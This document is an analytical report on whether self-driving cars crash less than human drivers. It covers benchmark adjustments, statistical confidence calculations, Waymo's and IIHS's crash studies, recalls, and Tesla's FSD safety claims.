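Multiplying each rate by Waymo's share of miles and adding the results gives about 1.08 (Chen and colleagues report 1.07), so people who drove at Waymo's hours would crash about 7% more often than average. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later matched place, hour and day of the week together in four counties, which raised the human benchmark to between 1.41 and 1.71 times its unadjusted level, depending on the type of crash.

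Waymo staff wrote both studies, and most of the adjustments make Waymo's record look better. The reasoning is still right, and Waymo publishes its mileage for each cell so that others can repeat the location adjustment. However, the traffic counts cover small local roads poorly, and nobody has the data to match the weather. Matching the place and hour also doesn't account for who is driving, and drunk and tired drivers are part of the reason human crash rates are so high after midnight.

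### Newer cars and other people's mistakes

A robotaxi is usually a recent model with modern safety equipment, while the average car on the road is older. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with all human-driven cars and with those from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's rate of injury claims was 92% below that of all human-driven cars and 90% below that of the newer ones. These rounded figures imply that the newer cars' rate was about 20% below the average for human-driven cars. Their rate of property damage claims was about 14% lower. Part of the difference may arise because people who own newer cars drive differently.

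Fault is harder to account for. Waymo's crash counts include crashes for which few people would blame its car, such as being hit from behind while stopped at a red light. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, which it regards as a legal question. Counting only the crashes a car causes would require judging fault in the same way for self-driving cars and human drivers. Liability claims, in which an insurer pays for damage its customer caused, are the nearest substitute.

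There is also good reason to count every crash, whoever was at fault. If an appearing attack made a self-driving car brake hard for a false obstacle in fast traffic, the driver behind might hit it and take the legal blame. A comparison limited to at-fault crashes would miss much of the harm from these attacks.

### How much could be luck?

A fleet with a low crash rate may simply have been lucky. If crashes are independent and happen at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the number of crashes in *m* miles follows a Poisson distribution:

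> P(k crashes) = e^(−rm) × (rm)^k / k!

The product *rm* is the expected number of crashes. A 95% confidence interval contains the expected numbers that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. It excludes values so low that a count this high or higher would have had less than a 2.5% chance, and values so high that a count this low or lower would have had less than a 2.5% chance.

| Crashes observed | 95% confidence interval for the expected number |
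|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Waymo reports that at an earlier stage of its service, its cars had been in 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million miles (confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67). The human benchmark was 1.65 per million miles, so far above the interval that chance does not plausibly explain the gap. Almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 34 crashes, because the human figure is based on billions of miles.

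The interval accounts only for random variation. If unreported crashes make the human benchmark wrong, more miles will not correct it. The assumption that crashes are independent can also fail, since all the cars in a fleet may run the same software. A faulty update, or an attack that works on every car, could cause a cluster of crashes that would be almost impossible under the formula.

### How many miles without a death?

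Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013.

Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *F*, the fleet has to drive far enough that a death-free run would have a chance of only 1 − C if the rate were *F*:

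> (1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C
>
> n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F

The last step works because ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F* when *F* is tiny. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, and dividing that by 0.0000000109 gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

A single death changes the sum, because the fleet then has to show that one death or none would be unlikely at the human rate. If *x* is the number of deaths expected at that rate, the condition becomes:

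> e^(−x) × (1 + x) = 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below that of human drivers, a fleet that has had one death must drive about 435 million miles, a distance over which about 4.7 deaths would be expected at the human rate. With two deaths, it must drive about 578 million miles. A fleet that had one death in its first 275 million miles could claim only 80% confidence.

Showing that a fleet is clearly better takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if self-driving cars had 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing an improvement with 95% confidence. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that a fleet with 90% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would need about 340 million miles. Waymo had driven 271 million by June 2026 and says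 that this is still too few to compare fatal crashes alone.

The 275 million figure also depends on its unit, which is deaths per mile driven by everyone, on all roads. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death for the miles of both cars. If one of those cars were self-driving, the whole death would count against its fleet's own miles. Scanlon and colleagues count crashed vehicles instead, and report 1.8 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on surface streets. With that benchmark, the same formula requires about 166 million miles without a fatal crash.

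Software updates are another problem, because the formula assumes that *F* stays constant. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles on one version of its software and 75 million on the next, without a death. The combined miles support the claim of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, but only as an average across both versions. The 75 million miles on the new version rule out only rates above 4 per 100 million, so the update could have made the car more dangerous even though no one has died yet.

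Waymo argues for pooling miles from different software versions because splitting them would leave too few for a useful comparison. It adds that researchers have long pooled data on different manufacturers' automatic emergency braking systems, and that its most recent miles carry the most weight because its fleet has grown. Pooling is a reasonable way to judge the service's record so far, but it provides much weaker evidence about future software, which Waymo assesses separately before release.

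*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a system safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore what was known about the car before it started driving. Engineers have test results and design analysis, and road miles add to the confidence those provide. The objection is fair, but the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. The final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence in the car.

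### Which human driver?

Waymo mainly compares its cars with the average of all drivers in the same areas, because it wants to measure how its cars change the current number of crashes. It cites a RAND study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The average is also the only standard for which good mileage data exist. Its weakness is that it includes the worst drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%.

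A sober person deciding whether to take a robotaxi or drive would want a stricter comparison. A death rate 41% lower would be about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need to drive about 466 million miles without a death to beat it. This is only a rough guide, because it still counts the miles driven by drunk drivers and leaves out crashes in which a drunk driver hit a sober one.

Waymo uses a stricter standard when it tests software before release. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) compares its system in simulated conflicts with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road, and reports that the system avoided collisions better than the model. This test shows how the car responds to a given danger, but not how often it gets into danger. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for this ideal driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive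 in that state.

The Swiss Re comparison measures self-driving cars against human drivers of new cars. This standard suits someone choosing between a robotaxi and a new car with automatic emergency braking, and it separates the benefit of automation from the benefit of replacing old cars.

The fourth standard, set by the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, is the careful and competent driver. It resembles the test for careless driving, in which British courts consider what they would expect of a competent and careful driver. The standard excludes drunk and reckless drivers from the comparison, and it lets a regulator object to a specific dangerous manoeuvre before anyone has been hurt. But no database records how often careful and competent drivers crash, so the regulations will have to define the standard in measurable terms.

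To judge whether self-driving cars reduce deaths and injuries, the best starting point is to compare them with the average driver in the same place at the same hour, although a robotaxi may replace a sober taxi driver rather than a drunk motorist. The British standard, which uses a careful driver for comparison, is more demanding about attacks. A car that runs a stop sign because of a few stickers has done worse than a careful driver would, even if its fleet has a lower crash rate than the average motorist.

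### Miles with a human supervisor

When a person supervises the car, a crash usually requires two failures:

> crash rate = rate of dangerous errors by the system × share of those errors the driver fails to correct

Crash records from supervised driving can't show which system is ready to drive alone. Suppose one system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its drivers correct 99% of these errors, while another makes one every 1,000 miles and its drivers correct 99.9%. With supervision, both crash once every million miles. Without a driver, the first would crash every 10,000 miles and the second every 1,000.

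Drivers also decide when to use the system. If they switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the miles it does drive are easier than average. The 30-second rule in the Standing General Order captures crashes that follow a late takeover, but it doesn't correct for the difficult miles the system never drove.

Tesla's published comparisons for its customer cars measure the software and the driver together. They are useful for judging how safe supervised driving is, but they don't isolate the software's performance. To estimate that, developers can simulate what would have happened if the driver had not taken over each time, but the estimate then depends on the simulation.

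Driverless miles avoid most of this problem, but Waymo's cars can still ask remote staff for information in unusual situations, so Waymo's record measures the cars together with that support. Unlike a Level 2 driver, the staff only advise the car.

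## Do driverless cars with lidar crash less than human drivers?

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars carry lidar, radar and cameras. Other American operators publish little or nothing about how far their driverless cars travel, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo's newest figures, released on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to the end of June.

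### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It adjusts the human crash rates for location, and also adjusts the injury crash rates for unreported crashes. The counts in the table are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes. The confidence intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
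|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

Waymo's count of three serious crashes is compatible with an expected number between 0.6 and 8.8. That is 1% to 15% of the 58 expected at the human rate, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. But a count this small is sensitive to missing cases. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if the police report does, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90% instead of 95%.

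The airbag comparison is probably the most trustworthy of the three because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how badly a person is hurt. The reduction is 95% if only the Waymo car's own airbags count.

The results have also been stable. In June, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% for the same three outcomes over about 220 million miles, after adding airports and a fifth urban area, Atlanta.

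### Differences between cities

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes per million miles: Waymo / humans | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo / humans | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
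| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 87% | 92% |

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. The 90% reduction in San Francisco is therefore due more to a high human rate there than to unusually good driving by Waymo. San Francisco also accounts for more than half of the crashes expected at the human rate, both serious ones and those with any injury, so an error in the city's benchmark would affect the overall result.

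The overall finding holds without San Francisco. In the other four areas, Waymo had one serious crash, compared with about 25 expected at the human rate, and 73% fewer injury crashes. It had no serious crashes in Austin or Atlanta, but those results are weak evidence by themselves. At the human rate, there would have been only about two serious crashes in Atlanta, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none there about 15% of the time.

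### Why rear-end crashes fell least

Waymo also sorts its crashes by type. The table leaves out some smaller groups, and a dash means Waymo gives no separate airbag figure.

| Crash type | Injury crashes: expected | Injury crashes: Waymo | Change | Airbag crashes: expected | Airbag crashes: Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 241 | 12 | −95% |
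| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | 57 | 34 | −41% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | – | – | – |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | 54 | 0 | −100% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% | 23 | 3 | −87% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | – | – | – |
| Secondary, after another collision | 55 | 23 | −59% | 30 | 19 | not significant |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% | – | – | – |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but they would make up only about a sixth if its cars crashed at the human rate. One possible explanation is that a driverless car can avoid running into the vehicle ahead but has much less control over the driver behind. A study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, supports this explanation. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's cars ran into the back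 of another vehicle 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

Waymo's cars would probably be rear-ended more often than human drivers if they often braked dangerously for no reason. Their crash record can't show how they would behave if an attacker used false obstacles to trigger such stops.

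### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues wanted to compare Waymo's crashes with those in ordinary police records, without estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They started with 1,692 federal reports on automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. They then read the descriptions and excluded incidents off public roads, incidents in which a person was driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car, which left 736 incidents.

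Three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each of these crashes to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three had to agree on the answer. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

The 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles work out to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

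The result depends heavily on how the researchers cleaned the crash data. Before they judged severity, there were 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, or about 7.4 per million miles. That count includes minor scrapes, while the police-reported rate for human drivers leaves out most of theirs, so comparing the two would make Waymo look 83% worse than human drivers. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported up to June 2026, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

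The judgements were broadly consistent with the federal reports, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of those the researchers had rejected. Counting only the "yes" crashes would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human one, so including the "maybe" crashes made Waymo look worse.

The city results vary more:

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
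|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The press statement, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4% for Austin, a difference due to rounding. Either figure is almost meaningless because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there, and two crashes are compatible with anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 38 times as far in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than expected from its own benchmark.

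### Why the two sources differ

The institute's headline reduction of 68% includes minor crashes, while Waymo's 82% covers only crashes with a reported injury. For injury crashes alone, the institute's figure is 81%, close to Waymo's.

Part of that agreement is luck, because the methods differ in ways that partly cancel out. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, and it counts any injury that someone alleges against its cars. The institute does neither. For instance, if a person complained of pain but left the scene, its researchers judged that the crash would probably not have reached the police. They also separately listed seven Waymo crashes in which injuries were unknown. Counting all seven as injury crashes would reduce the institute's 81% to 72%.

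San Francisco is the largest disagreement. Waymo puts the human injury rate there at 6.71 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the institute puts it at 1.27. Three differences explain most of this:

> 1.27 × 1.47 × 2.4 × 1.4 ≈ 6.3

The factor of 1.47 is Waymo's correction for unreported injury crashes. The factor of 2.4 adjusts for location, because the institute's human data cover the whole urban area, including Oakland and its surroundings, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city of San Francisco. An earlier Waymo study found 5.86 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles in San Francisco County, about 2.4 times the institute's rate for the wider area. The last factor is the same study's adjustment for the busier parts of the county, where Waymo drove most. The calculation is approximate because the studies cover different years.

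The county is the better comparison, so the institute's 35% probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. Compared with the unadjusted county rate, the same 25 crashes would represent a reduction of about 73%. The institute's figure for human mileage in the area also rose by 29% in 2024, possibly because of a data error. This increase lowered the human crash rate in the year when Waymo drove most of its miles there.

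Using the institute's San Francisco benchmark of 1.27 instead of 6.71 in Waymo's calculation to June 2026 reduces the overall fall in injury crashes from 82% to about 68%, which is still a large gain.

### The journal study and insurance claims

Waymo's method has passed peer review in a journal. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied it to 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reports that the study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The later data show similar reductions in intersection and pedestrian crashes over almost five times the distance, which is useful evidence, though the later total includes the earlier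 miles.

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. Swiss Re and Waymo first compared liability claims over 3.8 million miles. Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. Their second study covered about 25 million miles and also compared Waymo with human drivers in newer cars. It found 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers overall.

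The fall in injury claims is larger than the 82% fall in injury crashes. That fits the finding that other people cause most of Waymo's crashes, because liability claims leave out most of those crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 driverless crashes. But neither comparison is fully independent. Waymo staff co-wrote the claims studies, and outsiders can't easily get the claims data.

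### Cruise, Zoox and operators in China

These results apply to Waymo and may not hold for other companies whose cars carry lidar. Cruise, which General Motors owned, reported 141 of the 736 crashes in the institute's sample. The researchers judged 50 of Cruise's crashes serious enough to report to the police, and 41 of those happened without a driver. Cruise's car was or may have been the main contributor in 22% of those 41, compared with 16% for Waymo. Without Cruise's mileage, we can't calculate a comparable crash rate from these counts.

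In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month. NHTSA later announced a settlement with the company over its failure to report the crash fully. A crash record that relies on companies' own reports can therefore be incomplete.

Amazon's Zoox reported 53 crashes, and the researchers counted 10 of them as possibly reportable to the police. The federal data list none of Zoox's crashes as driverless, so they provide almost no evidence of how its cars perform without a driver. The American reporting order does not cover Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai or WeRide in China, and none of the comparisons above includes their crashes or miles.

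### Objections to the evidence

Waymo's staff chose the method, and Waymo gains if the results are good. The company replies that its crash counts come from reports it must file by law, that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis, and that journals have reviewed its methods. The institute's study is a stronger answer to this conflict of interest because Teoh and Kidd chose a different method and still found a large reduction. But they used Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions, and the descriptions often had parts blacked out. They have also written guidelines for such studies with Waymo staff. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), the institute wants NHTSA to require every company to disclose its mileage, and Waymo supports better reporting rules.

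Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways (motorways) because its cars have driven few miles on them. The human crash rates also exclude freeways, so the comparison is fair for city streets. But it doesn't measure safety on freeways, where Waymo has had some of its most serious software problems this year.

**Weather and maps.** None of the five areas has much snow. Waymo correctly replies that the human drivers in the comparison had the same mild weather, but that doesn't show how the cars would do in a snowy winter. Quartz (2026) reports a similar concern from analysts, who point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes in the institute's sample happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, probably because the fleet does so much of its driving at night.

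**Remote helpers.** Critics ask whether a car is really driverless if it can ask a person for advice. Waymo says outside auditors have found its remote assistance in line with good industry practice. For passengers and pedestrians, the crash rate of the whole service matters more than whether the car or its helpers prevent the crashes. But a service with fewer or less capable helpers may not have the same low crash rate.

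An empty car has no occupants to injure, which may lower Waymo's injury rate. In the institute's sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved an empty car. At most 19% of those crashes injured anyone, compared with at most 45% when the car had passengers. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the others, Waymo's injury rate would still have been about 61% below the human rate. Waymo says that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

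Empty driving also adds traffic, which could offset some of the benefit. At the crash rates in Waymo's data, injury crashes would increase only if its cars drove more than five miles for each human mile they replaced. That calculation doesn't include any effect of the extra traffic on other drivers.

### Deaths

Federal reports describe at least two deaths in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In January 2025, an empty, stationary Waymo in San Francisco was involved in a multi-vehicle collision, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the federal record. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing for a right turn and letting a pedestrian cross. Another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in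 Tempe Arizona* (2025). Neither published account suggests that the Waymo caused the death.

Two deaths are too few to show whether Waymo prevents fatal crashes. The institute's human data include 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about six over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. If Waymo's cars were as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, they would have about a 6% chance of being in two or fewer over that distance. The record therefore suggests fewer deaths, but the evidence doesn't meet the usual 95% confidence standard, and one more death would weaken it considerably.

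Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence of how the software handles known dangers, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes that human drivers would never have made.

A single crash that happened after the latest data could raise Waymo's total of serious-injury crashes from three to five. On 16 November 2026, a fast-moving vehicle hit one of two Waymos that had stopped at a junction in Phoenix and pushed it into the other, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. Wong (2026), *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported that three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Although both Waymos were standing still, the crash could count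 twice because Waymo counts crashed vehicles.

### Recalls and investigations

Crash rates don't count dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, such as failing to stop for a school bus. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around such a bus.

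Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 to update the software in 3,067 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on before the bus turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. In one case in Austin, a Waymo briefly stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing. In these cases the car had evidently responded to the bus at first, so the fault was probably in how the software planned the car's next move.

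The problem continued after the update. Austin's school district had counted 23 violations by January 2026, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). The district asked Waymo not to operate while children travelled to and from school. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, began its own inquiry in January and had not determined a cause by September.

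In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of had happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Both statements can be true, since the later incidents may have happened before March or not led to citations. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

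NHTSA and the NTSB also opened investigations in January 2026 after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

Other recalls concern closed roads and roads where someone is directing traffic by hand. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed. These cars have lidar, radar, cameras and maps, and nobody had tampered with the signs.

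Two more recalls followed at the end of November, each covering all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled them to. The first problem closely resembles the one in June, so the earlier update apparently did not cover every kind of closure.

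## Do camera-only cars crash less than human drivers?

Customers have driven Tesla's camera-only cars billions of miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, while remaining responsible for watching the road. With FSD on, these cars probably have fewer serious crashes per mile than similar cars driven by hand, but that record depends on both the software and the driver. Tesla's robotaxis have driven perhaps two million miles without anyone supervising from inside the car, which is too few to show whether they are safer than people.

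### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

The most detailed data are in Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies prepared to win European approval for FSD. Its crash comparison covers North America from January to October 2025. Tesla calls a collision "major" if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. A "minor" collision sets off neither, but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The comparison leaves out gentler collisions. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it.

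The table compares FSD with Teslas that people drove by hand, with automatic emergency braking and similar safety features.

| Road type | FSD miles (millions) | FSD major collisions | FSD, per million miles | Driven by hand, per million miles | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway (motorway) | 1,206 | 142 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −45% (34–54%) |
| Main through road | 201 | 29 | 0.14 | 0.46 | −69% (55–78%) |
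| Busier urban street | 423 | 162 | 0.38 | 0.76 | −50% (41–57%) |
| Local access road | 82 | 49 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −40% (21–55%) |

Across all roads, FSD had 0.20 major collisions per million miles, 61% fewer than the 0.51 for hand-driven Teslas. Part of that difference is due to highways, which have the fewest major collisions per mile and made up 63% of FSD's miles but only 46% of hand-driven miles. If the hand-driven cars had split their miles between road types as FSD did, their rate would have been 0.39. At that rate, they would have had about 752 major collisions over the distance FSD drove. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer.

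That is still a large gap, and chance doesn't explain it. But the FSD group contains only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer and cameras, while the hand-driven group isn't limited to them. A car's age and equipment can greatly affect its crash rate. Tesla's oldest cars, which lack active safety features, had roughly two to three times as many major collisions per mile as the hand-driven cars in the table, depending on the road. Their drivers may differ too.

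Tesla also acknowledges that it did not adjust for weather, time of day, traffic or the difficulty of the situation, so the miles driven by hand may have been harder. It therefore describes its results as associations, not causal estimates from a randomised experiment.

Later figures show a similar rate. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion North American miles, or 0.19 per million. Critics think the record has since worsened. Motorhead's newsletter post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) uses federal crash reports to count 950 crashes in which airbags deployed involving Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026. Such crashes rose by 160% on highways and 186% on other roads from the year before.

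Those counts also include crashes with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, so dividing them by FSD's mileage would not give FSD's crash rate. The overall crash rate could also rise without the software getting worse if more miles were driven off highways. According to the same post, the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the 2025 rates, that shift alone would increase major collisions per mile by about 7%.

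### Why Tesla's headline claim is much larger

Tesla advertises a far bigger advantage than 49% because it compares FSD with the average American vehicle. Motorhead reports that the company now claims FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

Tesla calculates its American average from two federal sources. It divides the miles driven by all vehicles by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. The federal data do not split these crashes between highways and other roads the way Tesla does, so the company uses the ratio between the two from its own manually driven cars.

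In late 2025 this method gave one major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere. On FSD's mix of roads, that works out to about 1.15 per million miles. The headline gap then breaks down as follows:

> American average / FSD = 1.15 / 0.20 ≈ 6
>
> American average / hand-driven Tesla = 1.15 / 0.39 ≈ 3
>
> hand-driven Tesla / FSD = 0.39 / 0.20 ≈ 2

The sixfold advantage therefore includes a threefold advantage that Teslas have even with FSD off. That threefold advantage reflects newer cars, different drivers and a looser definition of a crash for everyone else. Only the remaining factor of two could be due to FSD.

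The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, also doubts the split by road type. In Tesla's baseline, driving off highways is about three times as dangerous as driving on them, whereas in federal figures the death rate is 1.92 times higher on rural roads. Koopman combines these into a discrepancy of 5.7 times. That number is hard to interpret because rural roads and highways are different categories, and deaths and airbag crashes are different measures. His concern is still sound, since a ratio taken from Teslas may not hold for other cars.

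### The senators' objections

In June 2026 the US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims, following a Reuters investigation. The letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), makes four objections to the method:

- Tesla compares its own airbag crashes with other people's tow-away crashes, although federal data on airbag crashes exist.
- It compares new Teslas with a much older national fleet.
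- It attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the last five seconds, while the federal reporting rule uses 30.
- Its count relies on data the car transmits, so it can miss a crash that destroys the transmitter.

The first two objections weaken the comparison with the American average, but not the one between Teslas. The fourth also applies to manually driven cars, so it would distort the comparison between Teslas only if FSD crashes were missing from the data more often than manual ones.

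The five-second limit is more serious. Suppose FSD drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting it. Tesla would count that as a crash in manual driving. But the 49% difference would disappear only if Tesla had left out about 370 such crashes, nearly as many as the 382 it counted. That seems unlikely, but outsiders can't check it without the company's records.

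The senators wrote to NHTSA rather than Tesla, asking whether the regulator had evaluated the claims or requested the data behind them, and wanted answers by 6 July. Tesla had already conceded in its published method that its assumptions could raise or lower the American average. The company argues that the comparison within its own fleet is the most direct one and shows a clear benefit. That is a reasonable defence of a twofold difference, but not of a ninefold one.

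European regulators have heard inflated claims too. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports that a Tesla manager told Swedish officials FSD could save 32,000 lives. That estimate used American data and assumed that every vehicle was a Tesla running FSD.

Federal crash reports are little help in checking any of this. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports, nearly 4,000 so far, and blacks out the description in 99.9% of them. Its share is large partly because its customers drive so many miles with driver assistance. Tesla also hides the software version, which makes it hard to tell an FSD crash from an Autopilot one.

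Journalists have had to identify the fatal crashes by matching times and places with local news. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported 236 crashes in July 2026, the most in any month, and four were fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added to the list of fatal crashes. These counts don't give a death rate for FSD, because they mix Autopilot and FSD crashes and lack matching mileage.

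In its European submission, Tesla attributes the low collision rates to the whole system, including the software, the driver's ability to take over, and the cabin camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention.

### The robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of FSD. Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data from July 2025 to September 2026. In 19 of them, an employee called a safety monitor was in the front seat. The other 24 happened without a monitor, all since May 2026. Calculating a crash rate for the cars with monitors would require knowing how many miles they drove.

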